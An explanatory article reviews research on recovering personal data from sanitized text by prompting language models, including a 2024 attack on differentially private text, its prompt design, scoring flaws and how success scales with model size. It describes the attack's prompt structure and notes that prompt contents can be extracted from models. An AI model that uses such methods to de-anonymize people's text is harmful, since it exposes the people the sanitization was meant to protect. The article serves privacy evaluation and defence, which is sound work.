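# Recovering personal data from sanitized text by prompting language models, and how success varies with model size

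## Sanitized text and what a prompted model can recover

Text sanitization alters a document to hide personal information while keeping it useful for some other purpose, such as medical research or the study of court rulings. Doing this by hand is slow. German courts still remove personal details manually and publish only about 2% of their rulings, according to *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026). Software is much faster. Presidio, a popular free tool from Microsoft, combines handwritten rules, which suit items such as phone numbers, with named entity recognition, which labels names, places and dates in running text. It then removes or replaces what it finds.

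Tools of this kind offer no formal guarantee of privacy. A patient reader with enough background knowledge can sometimes infer some of the missing information. In the last few years, researchers have tested whether anyone can recover it by giving the text to a language model and asking, and whether larger and newer models are better at this.

### One sentence, five treatments

Here is an invented sentence about an invented person:

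> Nora Feldt, a harbour pilot in Rotterdam, broke her wrist on King's Day, 27 April 2019, six days before she turned 40.

The versions below are handmade illustrations of the main methods.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Redaction | █████, a harbour pilot in █████, broke her wrist on King's Day, █████, six days before she turned 40. |
| Masking | [PERSON], a harbour pilot in [CITY], broke her wrist on King's Day, [DATE], six days before she turned 40. |
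| Surrogate replacement | Clara Visser, a harbour pilot in Hamburg, broke her wrist on King's Day, 9 June 2016, six days before she turned 40. |
| Word-level noise | nina feldman, a marina pilot near antwerp, cracked her elbow on king's day, 23 march 2017, five weeks before she went 38. |
| Paraphrase | A Dutch harbour pilot fractured her wrist on the King's Day holiday in 2019, just short of her fortieth birthday. |

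Redaction deletes an item or blacks it out. Masking replaces the item with a placeholder, usually one that shows the item's type. Ochs and Habernal use "masking" only for meaningless placeholders, such as asterisks, and call the use of typed placeholders "replacement". Surrogates are realistic but false details put in place of the real ones, so a reader cannot easily tell which details are false. Many papers call this pseudonymization, although in European law that word covers replacement that someone with additional information can reverse.

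Word-level noise needs no detector. It replaces every word, personal or not, with a randomly chosen word that tends to be close in meaning and is sometimes the same word, so much of the text can survive. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows a short self-introduction before and after such noise. The noise breaks the grammar but leaves the writer's first name, home city and place of origin. In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the whole passage, with some deliberate randomness in the choice of each next word. In the same example, the paraphrase loses the first name but keeps both places.

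A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or home address, can single out a person by itself. An indirect identifier can do so only in combination with others. For example, many people are harbour pilots and many people turned 40 in the spring of 2019, but perhaps only one Rotterdam harbour pilot turned 40 then. All five treatments above remove the name "Nora Feldt", but none removes all the indirect identifiers. Free text has more of these than a database does, since even a person's writing style can help identify them.

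### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

The models in these experiments are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further on requests paired with suitable answers so that they attempt a task described in ordinary words instead of just continuing the text. A person with black-box access to such a model can send it prompts and read its replies, but cannot see or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a chatbot account has this access. Pang and colleagues also treat the next-word probabilities that some paid interfaces return as black-box access, though their black-box attack uses only the model's reply, which it takes as the recovered text. An attacker with white-box access could also retrain the model on pairs of original and sanitized passages.

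An attacker may attempt reconstruction, re-identification or attribute inference. Reconstruction recovers the words or facts that sanitization removed, as when the model fills in "Rotterdam" in the masked sentence. Re-identification links the text to a real person, and it can succeed even if the original never contained a name, as with an unsigned review. Attribute inference deduces a personal fact that the text does not state, such as that the pilot lives in the Netherlands. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a paper on re-identification with web search, treats the step from inferred attributes to a specific identity as a separate and more recent line of work. It also cites research by Ko and colleagues in which harmless-looking analysis tasks revealed identities without any instruction to look for them.

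Recovering details from sanitized text differs from asking a model to recite its training data. An attacker seeking recital has no sanitized document, only perhaps an opening phrase for the model to continue word for word. Pang and colleagues cite an estimate that some models have memorized only about 1% of their training text, which makes verbatim recital hard to trigger. A sanitized copy gives the model far more information than an opening phrase, and the attacker needs to recover only the sensitive details.

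### Where a correct answer comes from

A model could get one of the missing details right in three ways, all of which are possible with the invented sentence.

The answer may follow from clues left in the text. With the name masked, "her" and "she" still show that the pilot is a woman, and "six days before she turned 40" shows that she was 39 that day. In the noisy version, "marina pilot" is an odd phrase, and "harbour" is the obvious replacement for "marina". Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, call this weakness contextual vulnerability. The noise is applied to each word separately, so the surrounding words still carry information about the one that changed.

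A model can also use general knowledge. King's Day is a Dutch public holiday that normally falls on 27 April, so a model that has learned this can fill in the day and month behind [DATE] and name the country. Her birthday is six days later, on 3 May. For [CITY], Rotterdam is a sensible guess because it has the largest port in Europe. The guess is correct here, but a model would probably make the same guess for a pilot in Amsterdam, and a test that counts only correct answers would treat the lucky guess as a recovery.

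The masked sentence contains no clue to the name "Nora Feldt". If a model supplies it, the model most likely memorized the sentence from a newspaper page in its training data and recalled it from the masked version. This is a real privacy risk for people whose details were once public, and it is the case Pang and colleagues had in mind. They reason that information may be public when a developer trains a model and become private later, and their formal definition of reconstruction covers only texts from the training data. Success on such texts would predict very little about whether a model can recover names from a hospital note that no model has seen. Ochs and Habernal suspect that many published success rates are inflated because the test texts were in the training data.

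A larger model plausibly uses context better and retains both more facts and more of its training text, so a score that rises with size doesn't by itself show which of these improved. Web search makes the cause even harder to identify, because a model can look up a newspaper page it hasn't memorized.

### Differential privacy and its version for words

With masking, nobody can say in advance how much the remaining text reveals. Differential privacy is an attempt to measure this. US standards agency NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describe it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

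The idea comes from databases. Let M be a computation with some randomness in it, such as a count of patients plus a random error, and let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

M would therefore have produced the same output with similar probability if that one record had been different. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means more protection. At ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the output carries no information about the record. At ε = 1, they may differ by a factor of up to 2.7, and at ε = 8, by a factor of up to nearly 3,000.

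To protect text at its source, before anyone has collected it into a database, the same bound has to hold between any two inputs, here any two words. This is local differential privacy, and it is a poor fit for language. As Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, point out, "wrist" would need a non-negligible chance of turning into any other word in the vocabulary, however unrelated, and the output would lose nearly all its meaning. They borrowed a weaker condition from research on location data, where a phone can usefully report a spot near its owner but not one on another continent. It is called metric differential privacy:

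Pr[M(x)=z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)) · Pr[M(x′)=z]

Here x and x′ are two possible original words, z is the word that appears in the sanitized text, and d(x,x′) is the distance between x and x′, which is small for words of similar meaning. The closer two words are, the more similar their output distributions must be, and ε sets how quickly the permitted difference grows with distance. Setting d to 1 for every pair of different words gives the local version.

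Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1, "wrist" and "elbow" are at distance 1, and "wrist" and "parliament" are at distance 5. An attacker sees "ankle" in the sanitized text. If "wrist" and "elbow" seemed equally likely beforehand, the output can shift the odds between them to at most 2.7 to 1, which is 73% confidence. For "wrist" and "parliament", the limit is 148 to 1. The condition therefore protects the choice of body part fairly well but hardly hides that the word was a body part. It also limits only what the output adds to the attacker's prior odds. A model that has learned which body parts people tend to break on holidays starts with better odds, and other words in the text can improve them further.

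Feyisetan and colleagues meet the condition by adding noise to word embeddings. An embedding model assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that places it near words of similar use. The procedure adds a random vector v to the word's vector and publishes the vocabulary word nearest to the resulting landing point. The probability density of v is proportional to exp(−ε‖v‖), so a landing point is less likely the farther it is from the original word. Very short jumps are still rare, because a space with many dimensions has far more room at a distance than close by. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distances from any landing point to two original words x and x′ differ by at most d(x,x′), the distance between those words, so the two densities at that point differ by at most a factor of e^(ε·d(x,x′)). Summing over all the landing points that yield a given output word preserves the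 bound.

A given privacy budget ε has no fixed meaning across word-level systems. In this procedure, the average length of the random jump is the number of dimensions divided by ε, so at ε = 12 it is about 4 with 50-dimensional vectors and 25 with 300-dimensional ones. Embeddings also differ in how far apart they place words. Feyisetan and colleagues warn that this ε is in general not comparable with the ε of ordinary differential privacy. It also applies to only one word at a time, and the budgets add up over a whole text.

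### Why the attacker's ability matters in law

Under Recital 26 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, data are anonymous, and the regulation does not apply, if nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time, the technology available and technological developments. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the EU's data protection board adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, interpret "means" broadly, to include anything from reading a document or searching the web to very complex analysis and inference, as well as techniques that a recipient could hire someone else to carry out. An inexpensive chatbot that can undo masking is therefore directly relevant to whether masked text counts as anonymous. The chance of identification has to be insignificant, but not zero. If better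 technology raises it past that point, anonymous data become personal again, and the board recommends that holders reassess the risk from time to time.

How strictly to apply the definition is disputed. Ochs and Habernal cite legal scholars who found that sanitized text becomes useless under the most stringent reading, which requires that even someone who holds the original be unable to match it to the sanitized copy. The EDPB is less strict and generally judges the risk from the position of each party for whom the text is meant to be anonymous. The definition looks stable for now. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep it in the current reform of the GDPR.

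The US rule for medical records, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), offers a checklist instead. Its Safe Harbor method, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, places smaller than a state and all parts of a date except the year. A hospital applying it to the invented sentence would delete Nora Feldt's name, Rotterdam, the date and the holiday. It could keep "harbour pilot" unless the job was distinctive enough to single her out. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Under the US health department's (HHS) *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, having read studies of re-identification techniques does not by itself amount to such knowledge,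 so a hospital that knew of the experiments on prompted models could still satisfy Safe Harbor. HIPAA's alternative route is closer to the European test because an expert must determine that the risk of identification is "very small" given what the recipient could do. Some experts put a time limit on their certificates because technology changes.

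## The 2024 attack on differentially private text

The question of whether larger and newer models recover more goes back to an experiment that Pang and colleagues posted in October 2024 and presented a year later at RAID, a computer security conference. They scrambled short Wikipedia passages with differentially private software and asked 14 language models to reconstruct the originals. At the weakest noise setting, 54% to 94% of replies, depending on the model, contained at least one detail that the noise had removed. Larger and newer models mostly did better. All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the method still matters because later work faces the same problems with scoring and training data.

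In the attack's scenario, some facts that a model learned in training have since become private. Retraining is expensive, so the operator leaves the model as it is and supplies sanitized documents along with each question. Pang and colleagues assume that an attacker obtains these documents, since other researchers had shown that users can extract hidden text from a model's prompt. They also assume that the attacker knows which sanitizer and privacy budget the operator used. The attacker then asks the model to undo the sanitizing.

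### The two sanitizers

One of the sanitizers is Feyisetan and colleagues' procedure, commonly called MadLib, which adds noise to each word's vector and publishes the nearest word. Pang and colleagues used it with the 50-dimensional version of GloVe, a public set of word embeddings. The noise then has an average length of about 12.5 at ε = 4, 6.3 at ε = 8 and 4.2 at ε = 12, the three settings in the experiment. The standard deviation is a seventh of the mean, so at a given ε every word moves about the same distance, and whether it turns into another word depends largely on how close its neighbours are. Words in sparse regions of the embedding often come back unchanged. Meisenbacher and colleagues explain that a later variant of MadLib tries to fix this weakness with a different measure of distance.

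Pang and colleagues show how sanitization at ε = 8 changes the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Eurovision Song Contest 2014. "Copenhagen" became "lewisham", "Denmark" became "netherlands" and "59th" became "31st". The title of the previous year's winning song, "Only Teardrops", became "episode three-inch". But "eurovision song", "2014" and "2013 contest" were unchanged, so a reader can easily tell which event the passage describes.

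The other sanitizer, DP-Prompt, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, designed it to hide who wrote a review. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the private text and ask for a paraphrase.
2. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Clip the scores, so that none lies below a floor b₁ or above a ceiling b₂.
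3. Divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, convert them into probabilities and draw the next token at random. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and the choice more random.
4. Add the token to the paraphrase and repeat, up to n tokens.

Clipping is what makes a privacy guarantee possible. The probability of token j is

p_j = exp(u_j/T) / Σ_k exp(u_k/T)

where u_j is its clipped score. If someone swaps the private text for any other text, no score can change by more than b₂ − b₁. The numerator therefore changes by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T), and so does the sum below it, which means that p_j changes by a factor of at most e^(2(b₂−b₁)/T). Over n tokens the exponents add up to

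ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

This bound holds between any two texts, however different, which is the strict local form of differential privacy. But with a clipping range of 10, a paraphrase of 80 tokens and T = 1, ε is 1,600, and doubling the temperature only lowers it to 800. A guarantee that lets probabilities differ by a factor of e^800 rules out almost nothing, so any real protection has to come from how the model happens to reword the text.

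Even this guarantee is doubtful in the experiment. Pang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 to paraphrase the text, and OpenAI does not reveal the model's scores, so outsiders cannot clip them. Utpala and colleagues had not clipped ChatGPT's scores for the same reason. They argued that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store scores within a finite range, but in that case nobody outside OpenAI can calculate ε. Their proof also assumes that the model was not trained on the kind of documents it is meant to protect, whereas Pang and colleagues assume that ChatGPT was trained on their test passages.

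A more practical problem with DP-Prompt is that paraphrasing can leave names and places unchanged. Utpala and colleagues warned that it might reveal explicit details such as zip codes. At T = 1.5, the paraphrase of the Eurovision passage keeps the year, the city, the country, the song, the singer and the venue. The best model recovered a missing detail from only 34% of the paraphrases. Pang and colleagues attributed the low figure partly to the paraphrases' failure to remove details, so it is not evidence that paraphrasing protects better than noise.

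### The prompt and the test passages

The attacker sends the model a single message with three parts. The first is an instruction to restore the original of an edited text, with a note that the model may have seen the original before. The second is an example of an original passage and its sanitized version, which the attacker can make by running any text through the same sanitizer. The third is the sanitized text to restore. The model answers once, with no follow-up questions, web search or retraining.

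The hint that the model may have seen the original encourages it to recall that text, but it can also use anything else it has learned. For the noisy Eurovision passage, ChatGPT-4 returned Copenhagen, Denmark, the 59th edition, the song title and the singer's name. It could not have worked out the title, "Only Teardrops", from "episode three-inch". More plausibly, it identified the event from the words that survived and then supplied facts about it. Those facts might come from the Wikipedia article itself or from any of the thousands of other pages about the contest. Claude 3 Opus even added details beyond the end of the original passage, which breaks off mid-sentence at "two semi-finals on". Its version continues with the dates of the semi-finals and the final and the names of the presenters.

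The passages come from WikiMIA, a collection that Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) built in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to test methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Because this is hard to check when developers keep that data secret, they chose texts by date. They collected 394 Wikipedia articles about events after 1 January 2023, which a model trained earlier cannot have been trained on, and called these non-members. They also picked 394 event articles created before 2017, which were probably in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia, and called these members. They then cut the articles to several fixed lengths.

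Pang and colleagues used 284 passages of 64 words from WikiMIA. They could not confirm that any of the 14 models had trained on these passages but assumed, as Shi and colleagues did, that the models had. According to *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), WikiMIA has 542 texts of this length, of which 52.4%, or 284, are members. The counts match, so the black-box experiment used only the older passages.

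The 14 models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two of Meta's Llama 3, two of Google's Gemma 2, three versions of ChatGPT and four of Claude. All were instruction-tuned. The weights of the Meta and Google models are public, but the attack did not use them.

### How a reply counted as a success

Pang and colleagues ran Flair, a free named entity recognition program, on the texts to decide what there was to recover. Everything it tagged counted as personally identifiable information. This definition is very broad, since Flair's 18 categories include people, places and organizations, but also nationalities, laws, works of art, percentages and plain numbers. In the Eurovision passage, the singer is the only person named, but even the "two" in "two semi-finals", which the noise had changed to "seven", belongs to one of the categories.

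Let O be the set of tagged items in the original, S the set in the sanitized text and R the set in the model's reply. The items that sanitizing removed are those in O but not in S, written O \ S. The model recovered the ones that are also in R. For each passage,

recall = |(O ∩ R) \ S| / |O \ S|

precision = |(O ∩ R) \ S| / |R \ S|

success = 1 if (O ∩ R) \ S contains at least one item, and 0 otherwise

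The published figures are averages of each measure over all the passages. The headline percentages are document success rates, which are averages of the last measure.

Here is an invented case, with capital letters ignored:

| Version | Text | Tagged items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nora Feldt moved from Rotterdam to Antwerp in 2019 with two dogs. | Nora Feldt, Rotterdam, Antwerp, 2019, two |
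| Sanitized | nina feldman relocated toward utrecht near ghent in 2019 with three cats | nina feldman, utrecht, ghent, 2019, three |
| Reply | Anna Feldman moved from Rotterdam to Ghent in 2019 with two cats. | Anna Feldman, Rotterdam, Ghent, 2019, two |

The original text has five items. The noise left the year unchanged, so four remain to be recovered. The reply adds Anna Feldman, Rotterdam and "two", none of which is in the sanitized text. Rotterdam and "two" are correct, so recall is 2/4 and precision is 2/3. The passage counts as a full success even though the model got the woman's name wrong, and it would still count as one if the model had restored only the number of dogs.

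Document success can therefore be high even when recall is low. Suppose a passage is missing eight items and a model has an independent 20% chance of restoring each one. The chance that it restores at least one is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Even in the run with the experiment's highest success rate, 94%, the model recovered an average of only 56% of the removed items per passage.

Precision can also be misleading. "Ghent" is wrong in the example, but it does not lower precision because the model copied it from the sanitized text, and copied details are not counted. A true statement counts as an error if the 64 words do not contain it, as with the semi-final dates that Claude supplied. Low precision in this experiment can therefore be a sign that a model had more information about the event than the 64 words contain.

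All three measures also depend on how well the tagger works on lower-case, ungrammatical text. If it misses a name that survived the noise, that name counts as removed, and a model that only copies and capitalizes it appears to have recovered it. This would inflate recall and success, but it is hard to tell by how much.

The matching is exact, so "2014 July 8" does not match "8 July 2014". To allow for such cases, Pang and colleagues also had ChatGPT-3.5 rate how well the key information in two texts agreed, on a scale up to 10. This rating also counts information that survived sanitizing, so it is a poor measure of what an attack adds. For the paraphrased passages, it was mostly around 9, even though the models recovered hardly any missing details.

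### The test on unseen text

Pang and colleagues attribute the models' success to training on the original passages. If they are right, the attack should do much worse on passages outside the training data. They write that they could not test this on the 14 models because the developers have not published that data.

Pang and colleagues instead used nine smaller models, with 350 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. These models are not instruction-tuned, so a prompt alone would not work. The researchers used their white-box attack, first fine-tuning each model on 8,000 pairs of noisy and original Wikipedia passages from the Pile. They then tested it on 1,000 other Wikipedia passages from the Pile, which were in the model's original training data, and on passages from WikiMIA that were not.

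The results were nearly the same for seen and unseen passages. At ε = 12, the document success rate averaged over the nine models was 45.0% on seen passages and 44.5% on unseen ones, and recall was 11.6% and 10.6%. At ε = 8, success was 34.5% and 31.7%. For individual models the gap was as large as 11 points, with some doing better on seen passages and others on unseen ones. This suggests that the models relied mostly on context, general knowledge and what they had learned about the noise from fine-tuning, rather than on earlier exposure to the passages.

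OPT-6.7B, the best of the nine models, succeeded on 64% of the unseen passages, about as often as the smallest Llama 2 did in the black-box experiment on passages it had presumably seen. That result is hard to reconcile with Pang and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on a limited amount of text are not capable enough to carry out the attack.

Still, the finding may not carry over to the 14 prompted models, most of which are much larger. When Shi and colleagues tested four sizes of the first Llama model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, training texts became easier to detect as the models grew, probably because larger models memorize more. The seen and unseen passages also differ in subject, since the seen ones come from Wikipedia articles in general and the unseen ones from articles about events. Event articles tend to contain many dates and places, which give a model more chances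 to restore at least one item. This could hide a real advantage of having seen the text. Testing the same fine-tuned models on the 284 older WikiMIA passages would have avoided this problem.

The unseen passages were almost certainly WikiMIA's non-members. WikiMIA has 542 texts of this length, of which 284 are members and 258 are non-members. Pang and colleagues report 27 success rates for the unseen passages, covering nine models at three noise levels, and each corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 258. For example, 34.88% is 90 texts and 60.47% is 156. Neither percentage is possible with 284 texts, although the black-box percentages are consistent with 284.

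Pang and colleagues already had suitable passages for the black-box test they describe as infeasible. WikiMIA was built because developers keep training data secret. Its passages about events after a model's training are new to that model, whatever else it trained on. Sending the 258 passages to all 14 models at all three noise levels would have taken 10,836 prompts, slightly fewer than the original experiment. If the success rates had stayed about the same, memorization of the passages could not have been the main explanation for the attack's success. A steep fall would have suggested that the models depended on having trained on text about the events.

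The newer passages would not have been new to every model. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) treats WikiMIA as usable only for models released before 2023, which would exclude all 14 models. This rule is cautious because a model's training data can end many months before its release. The older models in the experiment, Llama 2 and ChatGPT-3.5, were the most likely to have training data that predated the events of 2023. The training data of the latest models probably covered some of those events.

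However, the newer models could have served as a comparison. WikiMIA's two halves come from different periods, and *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) suggests that this alone may explain why one detection method works well on it. The 2023 passages might also simply be harder or easier to restore. A model trained on both halves would show the difference in difficulty. If an older model then did worse on the 2023 passages by a much wider margin, the extra gap would roughly estimate the effect of exposure. That gap would have to be fairly large, because with 284 and 258 passages a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be chance.

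Even a clear gap would not show whether the older model lacked a memorized passage or ordinary knowledge of the facts, because its training data would contain neither the Wikipedia article about a 2023 event nor any other report of it. Telling these apart would require writing new passages about old events, such as a paragraph on the 2014 Eurovision contest, and sanitizing those. A model that restored them equally well would be relying on facts about the contest, since the wording would be new.

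Researchers can now also estimate whether a closed model was trained on a particular text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* describes a method that repeatedly prompts a model for the next word of a passage and measures how close the answers are to the real word. It then repeats this with other texts placed before the passage, either ones known to be in the training data (members) or ones known not to be (non-members). On 240 short texts from an updated WikiMIA, the method ranked a member above a non-member 91% of the time for GPT-5-Chat, at a cost of about $267, and 66% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. An experimenter could use such estimates to sort test passages into those a model was probably trained on and those it probably was not, and compare recovery between the groups. But members and non-members in the updated WikiMIA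 also differ by date, so part of the 91% may reflect the period a text comes from.

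## Larger and newer models in the 2024 experiment

Pang and colleagues concluded that their black-box attack works better with larger models, based on tests of models with public weights, and with newer models, based on tests of commercial ones. Their results mostly support this at the weakest noise setting, but less so at stronger noise settings and on paraphrased text.

The table shows document success in percent, with recall in brackets. The first three columns of results are for word-level noise and the last is for paraphrases at a temperature of 1.0. "7B" means 7 billion parameters.

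| Model | ε = 12 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.7 (18.2) | 38.4 (6.8) | 3.5 (0.4) | 6.7 (2.3) |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5 (16.2) | 18.3 (3.5) | 1.1 (0.1) | 12.3 (5.2) |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2 (23.1) | 44.0 (8.0) | 3.5 (0.3) | 13.0 (4.8) |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3 (20.5) | 51.1 (10.0) | 8.1 (0.9) | 12.3 (5.1) |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 (31.6) | 59.5 (12.5) | 6.0 (0.6) | 16.5 (6.5) |
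| Gemma 2 9B | 70.8 (20.9) | 45.1 (9.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 17.3 (6.5) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.4 (24.6) | 54.9 (11.5) | 0.4 (0.0) | 23.2 (8.9) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 81.0 (31.6) | 62.3 (14.4) | 6.7 (0.7) | 9.2 (3.5) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 88.4 (45.1) | 68.0 (17.5) | 5.6 (0.6) | 20.4 (8.4) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 91.2 (46.6) | 65.5 (16.7) | 6.3 (0.7) | 8.8 (4.1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.4 (23.8) | 50.0 (10.6) | 4.9 (0.5) | 4.9 (1.8) |
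| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 (36.3) | 58.1 (16.1) | 4.9 (0.6) | 23.2 (10.3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.0 (56.7) | 78.9 (29.3) | 12.0 (1.5) | 30.6 (14.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 (56.4) | 77.1 (26.8) | 9.2 (1.0) | 31.0 (14.2) |

At ε = 12, the largest model in each of the three families with public weights beat the smallest. The exception to the trend was Llama 2 13B, which did worse than the 7B version and had the lowest success rate of all 14 models. The amount of noise mattered more than the choice of model, since the best result at ε = 4 was below the worst at ε = 8.

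### Which differences could be chance

Each success rate is a count out of 284 passages. Llama 2 7B's 62.7%, for example, is 178 passages. A different set of 284 would have given a somewhat different count, and the standard error measures how much such counts typically vary. For a success rate p on n passages, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a standard error of 2.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.8² + 2.3²), or 3.6 points. The observed difference is 14.1 points, about 3.9 standard errors. Two equally capable models would differ by more than two standard errors in only about one in 20 comparisons.

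The next table applies the same calculation to other pairs. It shows the change in document success in percentage points, with the size of that change, measured in standard errors, in brackets.

| Comparison | ε = 12 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | −9.2 (2.2) | −20.1 (5.4) |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | +9.5 (2.4) | +5.6 (1.4) |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | +14.1 (3.9) | +8.5 (2.0) |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | +4.6 (1.2) | +9.9 (2.4) |
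| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | +10.2 (2.9) | +15.5 (3.7) |
| ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-4o | +2.8 (1.1) | −2.5 (0.6) |
| Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Opus | +28.5 (8.9) | +28.9 (7.5) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.1 (3.2) | +19.0 (4.9) |

The Llama 3 gain at ε = 12 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 2's gain at that setting could easily be due to chance, although the larger Gemma also did better at ε = 8. The 14 models form 91 pairs, and four or five of those would differ by more than two standard errors even if all the models were equally good, so an isolated difference of that size is weak evidence that one model is better.

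These calculations are too cautious because the samples were not independent. All the models worked on the same passages, so none of them had an easier set. A paired test takes this into account. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired results as

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across passages. If both models tend to succeed on the same passages, r is positive and the error shrinks.

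When two models are scored yes or no on the same passages, the statistical significance of the difference between them depends only on the passages where they disagree. If only the larger model succeeds on b passages and only the smaller one succeeds on c, the difference is about (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors. Gemma 2 27B succeeded on 214 passages and the 9B version on 201, so b − c is 13. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 112 passages, and the difference would be 1.2 standard errors. If they disagreed on only 39, with the larger model succeeding on 26 of these and the smaller on 13, the difference would be 2.1 standard errors. The published averages are compatible with both cases, and telling them apart would require a list of the passages on which each model succeeded.

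The standard error of the paired difference can be estimated roughly without that list. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that this error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. If that is true here, the unpaired calculation overstates the error by a factor of about 1.4. The gains would then be about 5.6 standard errors for Llama 3 at ε = 12, 3.4 for Llama 2 from 7B to 70B, and 1.7 for Gemma 2. The drop from Llama 2 7B to 13B would be about 3.1 standard errors. Wang's data come from benchmarks that score correct answers rather than text recovery, so these numbers are only a guide.

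The experiment was also too small to detect modest gains reliably. Miller's sample-size formula implies that 284 passages give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points between two models that perform about as well as the Gemmas. A paired test would lower the detectable difference to about 7.5 points if Wang's rule holds. The experiment used all of WikiMIA's older passages of this length, but the researchers could have sent each one to a model several times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the error from random variation in a model's replies, which Wang found is usually larger than the error from the choice of questions.

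### Why Llama 2 13B did worse than 7B

Llama 2 13B recovered less than the 7B version at all three noise settings. At ε = 8 its success rate was less than half that of the 7B version, a gap of 5.4 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Pang and colleagues suggest that the prompt probably suited this model badly, although they also write that they adjusted the prompt for different models. They also point to an online forum where users had found 13B worse than 7B on some measures, but the forum posts do not explain why.

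The results on paraphrased text help test the prompt explanation. On that text, 13B beat 7B at all three temperatures, by 12.3% to 6.7%, 13.0% to 6.7% and 11.6% to 5.6%. Each gap is between 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors. A model that generally misunderstood the instruction would be unlikely to beat the smaller model at every temperature.

On noisy text, 13B had 85% as many successes as 7B at ε = 12, 48% as many at ε = 8 and 30% as many at ε = 4. This is also evidence against a simple failure such as refusing a fixed share of requests, which would have reduced 13B's successes by the same proportion at every setting. If the prompt caused 13B's lower success, it did so mainly on badly garbled text.

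However, the paraphrase results do not prove that 13B followed the instruction better. ChatGPT-3.5 rated how well the key information in the replies matched the originals, and the average was about 7 out of 10 for 13B and 9 for 7B. 13B apparently changed more of the text, often for the worse, which gave it more chances to restore at least one missing detail.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change Llama 2's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2 and other models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying only details such as capitalization and the punctuation between parts of the prompt. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats. When the 13B and 70B models were at least two points apart in one format, there was a 14% chance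 that another format would reverse their order by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significant difference between two model sizes can therefore depend on the prompt format, and the standard errors above do not account for this.

Some of this sensitivity may come from scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 versions of each prompt. One of the models was Gemma 2 9B, which Pang and colleagues had also used. When fixed rules scored its answers to a set of multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Document success also depends on exact matches, but one match anywhere in a passage is enough, so differences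 in wording probably don't explain a 20-point gap. Running Llama 2 7B and 13B with several prompts would directly test Pang and colleagues' explanation.

### Size in the fine-tuned models

Pang and colleagues found a similar trend with model size in their white-box attack, where they fine-tuned nine smaller models, though the effect of size was again uneven. They had 1,000 test passages for each of three text collections, so the standard errors are about half as large as in the black-box experiment.

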